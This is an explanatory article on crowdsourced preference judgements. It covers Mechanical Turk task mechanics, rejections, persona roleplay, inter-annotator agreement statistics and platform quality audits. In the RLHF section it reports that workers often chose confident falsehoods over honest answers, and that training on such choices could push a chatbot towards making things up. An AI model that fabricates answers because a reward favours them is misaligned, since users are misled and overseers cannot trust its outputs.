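# Crowdsourced preference judgements and persona roleplay on Mechanical Turk and similar platforms

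## How a preference task runs on a crowd platform

Crowdsourced preference judgements are choices that online workers make, for a small payment, between versions of something. The versions might be translations or summaries, but now they are often two AI-generated answers to the same question. Developers use the choices to train AI systems, and researchers use them to compare systems or study what people like. Workers usually give their own preference. Sometimes the task includes a persona, a description of a real or invented person, and the worker has to choose as that person would.

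Amazon Mechanical Turk was the best-known marketplace for this work for two decades. It closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026). Much of the research on crowd judgements took place there, and today's platforms kept many of its features, so this section starts with it.

### From posting to payment

A job on Mechanical Turk was called a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. Each HIT was self-contained, and a worker could complete and submit it for a reward. The requester was the person or organisation that posted the HIT, paid for it and could reject the result. One HIT could go to many workers, and each worker's completion of it counted as one assignment, so a HIT with five assignments was done by five different people.

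Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, ran a preference task there to find out how much people mind falsehoods in a chatbot's answers. In the first of their four experiments, they showed ChatGPT answers in two versions, one ordinary and one with every sentence marked. True facts were bold and underlined, false ones were crossed out in grey, and opinions were in regular type. The instructions ended, "You are required to select the response that you prefer better." Each participant saw five pairs. The researchers randomised the order of the pairs and which version appeared on the left, since a worker in a hurry may favour one side, and a fixed layout would make that habit look like a preference. Judging which of two responses to the same prompt is better or preferred is called a pairwise comparison.

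To post such a task, a requester filled in the fields listed in Amazon's *HIT attributes*: a title, a description, keywords, the reward, the time a worker had to finish, how long the HIT stayed on offer, how many workers could do it, which workers were eligible, and the delay after which unreviewed work was automatically approved. Amazon warned that a very long time limit could put workers off, because the job would seem to take too long for the reward.

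The conditions on who could take part were called qualifications. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues set three: an approval rate above 99%, more than 1,000 approved tasks, and a location in the United States. The task minimum was needed because the approval rate alone would have let in complete beginners. According to Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*, the system showed a rate of 100% for anyone who had submitted fewer than 100 assignments. Amazon also stored the rate as a whole number, so a filter set literally to "greater than 99" would have admitted only workers showing 100. Location was based on the address workers gave. A requester could also write a custom test, or ask for "Masters", an elite group that Amazon picked with statistical models of past performance.

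The reward was $0.50 for about three minutes, or roughly $10 an hour. Amazon also charged the requester 20% of the reward, plus another 20% if a HIT had ten or more assignments. Across the four experiments 300 people took part, so the workers received $150 and Amazon's fee would have been $60, or $30 if the researchers had split the job into small HITs. Splitting was a well-known way to avoid the second charge. In *How to Avoid MTurk’s Extra 20% Price Gouge*, Foster gave fellow academics click-by-click instructions, and the crucial step was to set the number of assignments to nine or fewer.

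According to Amazon's *FAQs*, workers saw a list of HITs open to them and clicked a button to accept one, which started a timer. After they submitted their work, another similar HIT appeared, and the requester had up to 30 days to approve or reject the submission. Workers were paid only after approval, but if the requester did not respond in time, the work was approved automatically.

### What a rejection cost

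Under Amazon's *Participation Agreement*, a requester could reject work only for "good cause", and rejection cancelled the payment. Amazon did not settle disputes, but the worker could ask the requester to reconsider. The requester owned the answers as soon as the worker did the task, and so kept the data even after refusing to pay.

A rejection on a task like the one above lost the worker fifty cents, but the damage to their approval rate was worse, because requesters used that rate to decide who could see their HITs. If one requester rejects a batch of 20 assignments from a worker with 1,000 approvals and no earlier rejections, the worker's rate falls to 98%. Getting back to 99% takes 980 more approvals without another rejection, or 49 hours of work at three minutes per assignment. Until then, the worker can only take tasks from requesters who accept a 98% rate.

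Workers regularly complained about mass rejections of this kind. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, lists them among the problems she dealt with as an organiser at Turkopticon, a worker-run advocacy group. Turkopticon's petition to Amazon's managers, *END THE HARM OF MASS REJECTIONS*, asked for a cap, such as ten a day, on how many rejections could count against a worker when a requester rejected everything. Under that rule, the worker in the example above would have stayed at 99%.

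Amazon told requesters that most workers "zealously guard their approval rating" and avoid anyone who seems to reject work unfairly. It also told requesters not to penalise a worker for misreading unclear instructions, and let them reverse a rejection within 30 days. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* and found the same anxiety about approval rates. They also found that some defences against careless work achieved little. When requesters set a minimum response time, for example, workers often did something else until the time had passed. Requiring the Masters qualification excluded everyone who had joined after 2019, because Amazon had stopped granting it.

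Preference questions have no answer key, so a requester who suspects careless work can look at speed, use attention checks (questions with a known answer, inserted to find workers who are not reading), or compare each worker with the others. A worker who expects to be compared with the others does best by guessing what most people will pick, and if the task includes a persona, the safest guess is the stereotype. This is an argument from incentives, and to confirm it, a study would have to vary the threat of rejection and see whether the answers change. The effect would not require workers to be lazy or dishonest, so filtering for good workers would not remove it.

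### Whose preference the answer records

*Fool Me, Fool Me* collected first-person judgements, in which each worker reported their own preference. The researchers could instead have given workers a persona, such as a retired nurse of seventy who looks up her prescriptions on ChatGPT, and told them to answer as her or to predict which version she would choose. Both methods produce roleplayed judgements, which are choices made on behalf of someone else. If the researchers had asked how retired nurses in general would judge the marked version, they would have collected group estimates.

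Workers' answers can easily be reliable without being valid. Reliability is how far judgements repeat, across workers or for the same worker on another day, and researchers often express it through an agreement statistic such as Cohen's kappa. Validity is how far judgements match what they are meant to measure, which for a persona task is the real preferences of the people described. If 95 workers out of 100 say the nurse would want the marked version, their judgements are highly reliable, but nobody knows whether they are valid until someone asks retired nurses. The workers may agree because they understand her situation or because they share a stereotype of elderly nurses, and the level of agreement could be the same either way.

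First-person answers have their own validity problems, as *Fool Me, Fool Me* shows. Participants chose the unmarked version in 60.1% of comparisons. In another experiment, the instructions told participants that one answer admitted to not knowing about a recent event while the other gave false information, and they chose the false one 69.6% of the time. Yet in their feedback, participants rated accurate responses as more important than confident but inaccurate ones. Some also commented that the unmarked version looked neater, so "prefer" evidently covered layout as well as truth.

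A small change in the task also affected participants' choices. In a variant of the marking experiment, the rejected version disappeared after each choice, and the participant had to say whether a sentence in the chosen version was true, false or not a fact. A wrong answer meant a 30-second wait. The share choosing the unmarked version fell to 51%. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues attribute this to participants having to take responsibility for their choice, but acknowledge that some may have switched to the marked version to avoid the delay. The same check barely reduced the preference for confident falsehoods (68.25%), perhaps because the instructions had already revealed which answer was false, so the check was easy whichever answer a participant had picked.

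The paper's significance tests treat the 370 choices in the first experiment as independent, although 74 people made five each. In the worst case, where everybody made the same choice all five times, there are only 74 independent data points, and the chi-squared value drops from 15.6 to about 3.1, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The preference for confident falsehoods remains significant under the same assumption, with its chi-squared value falling from 54.4 to 10.9. Giving each worker more pairs is a cheap way to collect judgements, but it adds much less evidence about people than the total number of judgements suggests.

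### From choices to scores

Developers collect comparisons mostly because judging is easier than writing: people can say which of two answers is better long before they could produce the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the comparisons train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on RLHF, gives the usual link between choices and scores, a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

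$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and if A scores 1 point higher, people choose it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones.

With the 247 choices for the false answer and the 108 for the honest one, this formula gives the false answer a score about 0.83 higher. Training a chatbot against that score would push it towards making things up, which is the worry Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues raise about RLHF. Their result doesn't show that this happens in practice, since a laboratory can give raters criteria instead of asking only which answer they prefer. In 2022, OpenAI gave the people who ranked answers for its InstructGPT model pages of guidance on what counted as helpful, truthful and harmless.

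Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public leaderboard, also uses comparisons to rank finished systems. Visitors compare answers from two models and can declare a tie. *Fool Me, Fool Me* allowed no ties, and neither did the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. Lambert treats such details as choices that change the data. He also points out that a reward model reduces all the influences on a judgement to one number, including the annotator's psychology and culture and any nudges from the interface. Roleplay adds another influence. Once a choice is recorded as "A over B", the score doesn't show whether it came from a retired nurse or from someone imagining one.

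### After Mechanical Turk

Amazon closed the marketplace to new customers on 30 July 2026 and announced the full shutdown on 25 August. According to Kauffman, more than 500,000 workers had once signed up, and workers had about a month's warning. Requesters had until 30 October to review the last submissions, and any they did not review were approved automatically. Transaction histories remain available until 28 January 2027. Amazon also removed the option to send labelling and review jobs to the same workers through two of its other services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI.

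Two of the main alternatives to Mechanical Turk for academic studies are Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect, now also called Connect AI. The terms below come from the companies' own pages, chiefly Prolific's *What is your pricing?* and CloudResearch's guidance for researchers on costs.

| | Mechanical Turk (until closure) | Prolific | CloudResearch Connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee on top of workers' pay | 20%, or 40% with ten or more assignments per HIT | 33.3% academic and non-profit, 42.857% corporate | 25% academic and non-profit, 40% others |
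| Minimum pay | Left to the requester | $8 an hour; $12 recommended | $7.50 an hour |
| Automatic approval | Within 30 days | After 21 days | Within 14 days |
| Grounds for rejection | "Good cause" | Published list of valid reasons | Published list; at most 20% of participants |
| Academic's cost for one $0.50 task | $0.70, or $0.60 in small HITs | $0.67 | $0.63 |

Prolific and Mechanical Turk differ more in their rejection rules than in their fees. According to Prolific's *Who should I reject?*, a researcher may not reject someone for scoring below a threshold on a study measure. The researcher can drop the data but still has to pay, and Prolific can overturn a rejection it considers invalid. A participant with unusual preferences therefore has less reason to fear rejection than a Mechanical Turk worker did. As a milder alternative to rejection, researchers can ask a participant to "return"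 a submission, for example after a technical fault or two failed comprehension checks.

CloudResearch's *Manage Participants* sets out similar limits for Connect, which also has a "Reject and Pay" button for researchers whose ethics boards require them to pay everyone. Participants still have reason to avoid rejections, though. Prolific removes people who get too many. Connect keeps an approval rating that researchers can filter on but participants can't see. CloudResearch's *Participant Approval Ratings* gives the example of a 99% rating for someone with five rejections in 500 projects.

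The price of recruiting particular kinds of people has also changed, which matters for personas. On Mechanical Turk, a requester who wanted only conservatives, or only liberals, paid an extra $0.40 per assignment. A filter for sex or age cost $0.50, as much as the whole reward in *Fool Me, Fool Me*. Asking any available worker to imagine being a conservative cost nothing extra. Prolific charges nothing extra for its existing filters, so when it already screens for a trait, a researcher can often ask people who have it for the same price as asking others to pretend. Roleplay is easier to justify when no filter exists or when the persona is one specific person.

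Much recent research on "crowdworkers" does not use Mechanical Turk, and the move away from it began well before the closure. Researchers can no longer rerun *Fool Me, Fool Me* on the marketplace where its participants worked. CloudResearch, which built a widely used toolkit on top of Mechanical Turk, wrote in May 2026 that almost all its customers had already moved to its newer products. It said fraud on Mechanical Turk drove them away, though it also sells the replacement. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as companies that now recruit people to train models. Lambert says a typical contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and that much of the first batches is thrown out. A "crowdworker" in a paper may therefore be a Mechanical Turk worker with a thousand approved tasks, a Prolific participant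 on guaranteed minimum pay, or a vendor's contractor working from instructions that outsiders never see.

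## How agreement between workers is measured

Researchers usually check preference judgements by giving the same pairs to more than one worker and counting how often their choices match. This count is hard to interpret on its own, because two workers choosing at random between two answers would match half the time.

### Correcting for chance

Percent agreement, written $P_o$ for "observed", is the number of items on which two workers made the same choice, divided by the number of items. Cohen's kappa compares it with $P_e$, the agreement they would reach by chance if each chose A and B at their usual rates but ignored the items:

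$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here $p_{1c}$ is the share of items on which the first worker chose option $c$, and $p_{2c}$ is the second worker's share. Suppose two workers judge 100 pairs in each of two jobs:

| | Balanced job | Lopsided job |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 40 | 85 |
| Both choose B | 40 | 5 |
| First chooses A, second B | 10 | 5 |
| First chooses B, second A | 10 | 5 |
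| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 |

The workers agree more often in the lopsided job, but kappa is lower because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. Two workers who each chose A at random 90% of the time would match on 82% of pairs. In the lopsided job, at least one worker chose B on 15 pairs, and both chose B on only five of those.

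In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They therefore agreed 99.5% of the time, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was zero.

Some researchers therefore also report Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement depends less on how common each answer is. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one yes-or-no question only 11.8% of the time. Kappa on that question was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. For the lopsided job above, AC1 would be 0.88. Because the two measures can differ this much, it helps if a paper also reports the raw counts.

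In a preference task, kappa also depends on what A and B stand for. Suppose A is the simpler answer in every pair of the lopsided job. If the researcher randomised the sides and recodes the same choices as "left" and "right", the 90 agreements split about evenly between the two, so chance agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80. The 0.80 measures whether workers pick the same answer more often than they would if they chose at random, while the 0.44 measures whether they agree on which pairs are exceptions to a general preference for simple answers.

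For persona tasks, kappa coded by simplicity can be more informative than kappa coded by position. If workers assume that a 70-year-old retired nurse always wants the simpler answer, they will agree almost perfectly when their choices are coded by position. When the same choices are coded by simplicity, kappa will be near zero or impossible to calculate, because the choices hardly depend on what else the answers contain.

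### How many pairs are enough

Kappa from a small sample is very uncertain. For $N$ pairs, its approximate standard error is

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{P_o(1-P_o)}{N(1-P_e)^2}}$$

With ten pairs, agreement of 0.80 and chance agreement of 0.50, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.16/2.5} \approx 0.25$. The 95% interval around a kappa of 0.60 runs from about 0.10 to 1.10. Kappa cannot exceed 1, so the upper end is a sign that the approximation works poorly with so few pairs. With 100 pairs, the standard error drops to 0.08 and the interval narrows to 0.44 to 0.76.

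Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, showed that earlier formulas for the standard error were wrong and seemed to make it too large. Their corrected formula still gives 0.08 for the balanced job, but gives 0.15 instead of 0.17 for the lopsided one. Even with 100 pairs in each job, the difference between kappas of 0.60 and 0.44 is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

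This casts doubt on the usual verbal labels for kappa values. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a common rule that values above 0.6 are acceptable and those above 0.8 are strong. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, James (2026) notes that such thresholds are not generally accepted and recommends reporting confidence intervals.

### More than two workers

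Cohen's kappa is for two people who both judged everything. Crowd platforms rarely work that way: five workers might complete one HIT and a different five the next. Fleiss' kappa handles this, provided every item gets the same number of judgements. If $n$ workers judge each of $N$ items, and $n_{ij}$ of them choose option $j$ for item $i$, then

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad \bar P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i P_i, \qquad \kappa_F = \frac{\bar P - \sum_j p_j^2}{1 - \sum_j p_j^2}$$

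$P_i$ is the share of worker pairs that agree on item $i$, and $p_j$ is the share of all choices that went to option $j$. When three workers split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so $P_i$ is one third.

In *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of automated evaluators for AI agents, three people judged 150 pairs and were unanimous on 77. Counting each of the other 73 as one third, since only one of the three pairings of judges agreed, gives average agreement of 67.6%. If chance agreement is one half, the corrected figure is 0.35, the same as the value the paper reports for its panel. Kappa for individual pairings of judges ranged widely, from 0.12 to 0.63.

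The statistic in *PADMÉ* was Krippendorff's alpha, which also works when some items have more judgements than others. That often happens after a requester removes workers who failed attention checks. Alpha compares the disagreement within items, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected if all the judgements were shuffled among the items, $D_e$. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures, gives the full formula:

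$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{x,x'} o_{xx'}\,\delta(x,x')}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{x,x'} n_x n_{x'}\,\delta(x,x')}$$

$o_{xx'}$ counts how often choices $x$ and $x'$ occur together on one item. Each pairing counts in both orders, and the count for an item with $m$ judgements is divided by $m-1$ so that items with many judgements don't dominate. $n_x$ is the number of times workers chose $x$, and $n$ is the total number of judgements. Items with a single judgement are excluded. The distance $\delta$ is 0 for identical choices and 1 for different ones, though on a graded scale the researcher can set larger distances for wider gaps. The balanced job has 20 disagreements and 100 choices of each kind, so alpha is $1 - 40/100.5 = 0.60$.

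For two workers, alpha is an older statistic, Scott's pi, with a small-sample correction, so James's description of it as equivalent to Cohen's kappa is only approximately true. Kappa uses each worker's own rate of choosing A, while pi uses the average of the two workers' rates (Gwet, 2008). If the first worker chose A and the second chose B in all 20 disagreements in the balanced job, kappa would rise from 0.60 to 0.62 and pi would stay at 0.60. Kappa therefore rises slightly when one worker leans towards A and the other towards B, even though they agree no more often.

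| Design | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| The same two workers judge every pair | Cohen's kappa |
| Each pair gets the same number of judgements, from changing workers | Fleiss' kappa |
| The number of judgements varies | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Two workers say "slightly" or "much" better | Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses |
| Several workers use a graded scale | Krippendorff's alpha with graded distances |
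| The analysis uses averages over workers | Intraclass correlation for averages |

Intraclass correlation, in the last row, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. It matters because an average can be much more reliable than the individual scores behind it. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for one annotator's grade was 0.571, but the reliability of the panel's average grade was 0.802. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which measures how people react to advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its judgements into random halves and found that reliability between the halves was 0.966 without an advertising label and 0.975 with one. Averages of enough roleplayed answers could be equally stable even if the answers reflected a stereotype.

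### Turning several choices into one

Developers often want one label for each pair to train or test an AI system, and they usually get it by majority vote. When used to find the right answer, majority vote assumes that each pair has one, that each worker is more likely than not to choose it, and that workers make errors independently. Under these assumptions, if three workers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time.

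In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people compared summaries of Reddit posts. On one part of the data, single labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. If labellers and researchers were each right 83% of the time and made their errors independently, the gain would be almost the same: any two people would agree on 72% of pairs, and a majority of three labellers would agree with a researcher on 78%. However, the figures would fit equally well if the "right" choice were only a taste that labellers and researchers happened to share.

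Majority vote gives careless and careful workers equal weight. Dawid and Skene's method, published in 1979, weights workers by their estimated error rates, without needing an answer key. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority choices, and uses them to estimate how often each worker records A when the answer is B, and the reverse. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to workers with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. With two options and equal error rates in both directions, a worker who is right with probability $p$ gets a weight of $\ln(p/(1-p))$. One worker who is right 90% of the time therefore outvotes two who are right 70% of the time, with a weight of 2.20 against their combined 1.69.

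The method still assumes that each item has a single right answer and that workers make errors independently. It usually also assumes that a worker's error rates are the same on every item. This is risky for preferences, because someone with unusual but steady tastes looks inaccurate, and the method gives their answers less weight. In a persona task, the same could happen to the only worker who has cared for retired nurses and knows that the other workers are wrong about them.

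*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which collected judgements of what a household robot should do, instead weighted participants by their consistency with their own earlier answers. Each participant saw 20 of the 1,800 scenarios a second time. This method doesn't penalise workers for minority tastes, but it also gives full weight to a worker who applies the same stereotype every time.

Bradley-Terry scores, which the previous section described as the link between choices and reward models, can be calculated without a right answer. The model assumes that each answer has one score for everybody and that the odds of choosing one answer over another depend only on the difference between their scores. It also makes strong predictions about pairs nobody has compared: if people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they should choose A over C 88% of the time. Lambert warns that real preferences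 can be circular and change with the framing of the question, so a single scale may not fit them.

The score doesn't distinguish a slight preference that everyone shares from firm disagreement. If 60% of judgements favour A over B, the score gap is 0.41 whether each worker chooses A 60% of the time or 60% of workers always choose A and the rest always choose B. Asking the same workers twice would separate the two cases, because they would repeat their choice 52% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

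### Agreement rates in preference datasets

Published agreement rates come from tasks with different numbers of options. A simple adjustment, known as Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, treats chance as one divided by the number of options $k$:

$$S = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers chose the same option as labellers from Scale AI on 46% of summarisation tasks. With four options to choose from, random guessing would have matched 25% of the time. The 46% rate is equivalent to about 64% with two options.

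The table compares this with the summarisation study, the InstructGPT study (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022), and Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Study | Whose choices | Agreement | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Researchers and labellers | 46% (chance 25%) | 0.28 |
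| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Two labellers | 72% | 0.44 |
| | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| | Researchers and labellers | 77% | 0.54 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two labellers who produced training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two labellers from a separate group | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers and crowdworkers | About 63% | 0.26 |

Some of these differences come from how the companies selected and managed workers. For the summarisation study, OpenAI kept labellers who, during paid training, agreed with its researchers. It showed them cases of disagreement and fired the weakest. Agreement also varied with the difficulty of the pairs, from about 65% to 85%. Researchers reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons with one another, but those judgements were not independent.

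InstructGPT's main group of about 40 contractors had passed a screening test. A separate group had not, but its members agreed with each other more often, so the test doesn't explain the high agreement rates. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The pairs within a ranking were so closely related that the reward model overfitted when OpenAI trained it on them as separate data points.

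Anthropic took a looser approach, largely leaving workers to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Most of its data came from Mechanical Turk workers with the Masters qualification, whom it selected for the quality of their conversations. It called the 63% agreement poor. That figure comes from about 320 examples, so sampling error alone is around five percentage points either way. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new annotators judged pairs from the same dataset and matched the original choices 59% of the time. Alpha among the new annotators was only 0.25, so the original workers were probably not the main reason for the low agreement.

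Workers sometimes disagree because a question combines several standards. Two workers can agree that one answer is more helpful and the other safer, and still choose differently overall. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety.

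In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for other causes of disagreement in two datasets that kept each annotator's choices. MultiPref has four judgements for each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Annotators disagreed on the better answer in 39% of pairs, not counting cases with only ties and slight preferences. The figure was 24% for HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators scored each answer separately. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

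The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and classified the likely reasons, sometimes more than one per pair. The most common was length, at 38% of disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, two answers about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift had 356 and 53 words. Formatting accounted for 20% and 32%, unclear requests for 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers for 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. However, they inferred the reasons from the texts, and an annotator who chose the short answer may have liked brevity or may have wanted to finish sooner.

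They also found that ordinary reward models scored one answer above the other by about as much on disputed pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every individual choice instead of the majority label.

### When the same person judges twice

To separate differences in taste from inconsistency, researchers need to know how often people repeat their own choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a small test of this. Participants from Prolific compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The chatbot had access to personal details about the participant for only one of the answers. The instructions said "Judge purely on which response you would prefer to receive as a user", and the five options ran from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten people came back after three days and judged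 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Chose the same side again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

A participant clicking the five options at random would land on the original side 40% of the time, not 50%, because one of the options is "about the same". Stronger preferences lasted better, as one would expect, but the evidence is weak. The 75 judgements came from only ten people, and even if they were all independent, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 22 points.

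A simple model that ignores ties helps to compare the 68% with agreement between different people. Suppose someone picks their preferred answer with probability $p$ each time. They repeat their choice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 68% when $p$ is 0.80. Two people with the same preferred answer and this same $p$ would also agree only 68% of the time, which is within the range of the two-option rates in the earlier table. If the workers in those studies were about as consistent as these ten, much of their disagreement could have come from individual workers' inconsistency, and differences in taste would explain less of it than Zhang and colleagues suggest.

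The paper's main result is that its reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate. But under the model above, a repeat rate of 73.9% corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.85, so a perfect predictor of people's leanings could get about 85% right.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched existing data for people who had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot answers, the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such cases. One participant scored the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers argue that many annotations are "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no opinion but are required to give one.

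In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators also gave lower harm ratings on average. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a systematic bias, but the rating scale could explain part of it, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent.

People may be more consistent when they judge something other than their own preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw pairs again in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. This test is lenient, because two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time, but a random rater would be very unlikely to pass it on every repeat in a long series.

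### Shared mistakes

All these measures compare workers' choices with other choices, so they miss mistakes that workers share or repeat. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. Two workers who never click the links will agree about such answers, and each will probably make the same choice again next week. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", and who will pass any consistency test even if the researcher meant something else.

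When workers share a mistake, adding more of them can make the majority vote less accurate. Suppose a misleading detail gives each worker only a 40% chance of choosing correctly. The majority vote of three workers will be right 35% of the time, and that of 25 workers only 15% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method can reduce accuracy further by giving the most weight to the workers who make the mistake most regularly.

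The InstructGPT labellers were judging partly on behalf of the users who wrote the prompts. OpenAI asked them to infer what each user had wanted, and acknowledged that their guess might differ from what the user meant. The labellers reached the same verdict 73% of the time, but the users never checked those verdicts.

Workers may even agree more when they choose on behalf of a persona, because they set aside their own tastes and work from the same few facts. For example, two workers who disagree about long answers when choosing for themselves may both pick the short one for a seventy-year-old nurse. Shared assumptions about a persona could also have raised the kappa values reported for PERSONA, a dataset built around invented people.

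## Audits of worker quality and AI-written answers

High agreement does not prove that workers read the answers, or even that a person made the choices. To check, researchers give the same task to several pools of participants, include questions that careless people get wrong, record mouse movements, and look for signs that a chatbot wrote a reply. The results vary a lot by platform and year.

### Mechanical Turk compared with other pools

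Complaints about Mechanical Turk grew sharply in the summer of 2018. *An MTurk Crisis?* (Chmielewski and Kucker, 2020) compared four waves of data from before, during and after that summer. During the summer, and to some extent afterwards, more participants failed validity checks, a standard personality questionnaire became less reliable, and well-established findings failed to replicate. Screening the data reduced these problems.

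Many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Leib Litman of CloudResearch found an international trade in survey-taking, including sales of Mechanical Turk worker IDs. *Shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, an audit of 38 surveys with 24,930 respondents, also found participants who were outside the United States or used servers that hid their location.

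*Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2020), a small preference study, found no such trouble. Participants watched two videos of an animated character talking and chose the one with more human-like movements. Twenty-four people did the task in a laboratory, 24 on Prolific and 24 on Mechanical Turk, where workers needed 10,000 completed HITs and a 98% approval rate. The groups did not differ significantly in preferences, agreement or time taken. However, the study could easily have missed a gap of 7 percentage points between two groups, even if each person's 15 choices were independent. If each person made the same choice all 15 times, it could have missed a gap of 28 points.

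The pay was also unusually high, at about $28 an hour. In an earlier study of similar videos, which paid $9, more than three-quarters of the Mechanical Turk participants dropped out or failed most of the attention checks. Jonell and colleagues suggest that pay explains the difference, but they had also changed the checks. Their videos contained a message telling people to report the video as broken, while the earlier ones had ruined sound or pictures for people to notice.

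Strict entry requirements were less effective in Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer's *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021). Workers who met them still failed to distinguish AI-written stories from human-written ones in their ratings, while English teachers succeeded. The workers did better when they saw both kinds of text side by side, which supports using pairwise comparison.

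*Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) is the most detailed comparison of platforms. The researchers gave the same survey to five groups of Americans. On Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch and Prolific, they paid participants $0.96 for about eight minutes and required 100 earlier surveys and a 95% approval rate. The CloudResearch group was also made up of Mechanical Turk workers, but its toolkit admitted only those the company had vetted. Another group came from Qualtrics, which draws on several commercial panels.

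| | Mechanical Turk | CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 500 | 505 | 496 | 575 | 555 |
| Solved 3 × 4 | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.7% | 91.7% |
| Recalled a colour named in the consent form | 75.8% | 95.8% | 98.6% | 93.6% | 92.8% |
| Identified the video they had watched | 52.2% | 81.8% | 83.5% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Correlation between two answers to the same question | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
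| Met all quality criteria | 26.4% | 62.0% | 67.9% | 53.2% | 52.8% |
| Cost per participant who met them | $4.36 | $2.00 | $1.90 | $8.17 | $0 |

There were three videos, so a guess would be right a third of the time. If everyone either remembered the video or guessed, about 28% of the Mechanical Turk participants remembered it, compared with 75% on Prolific.

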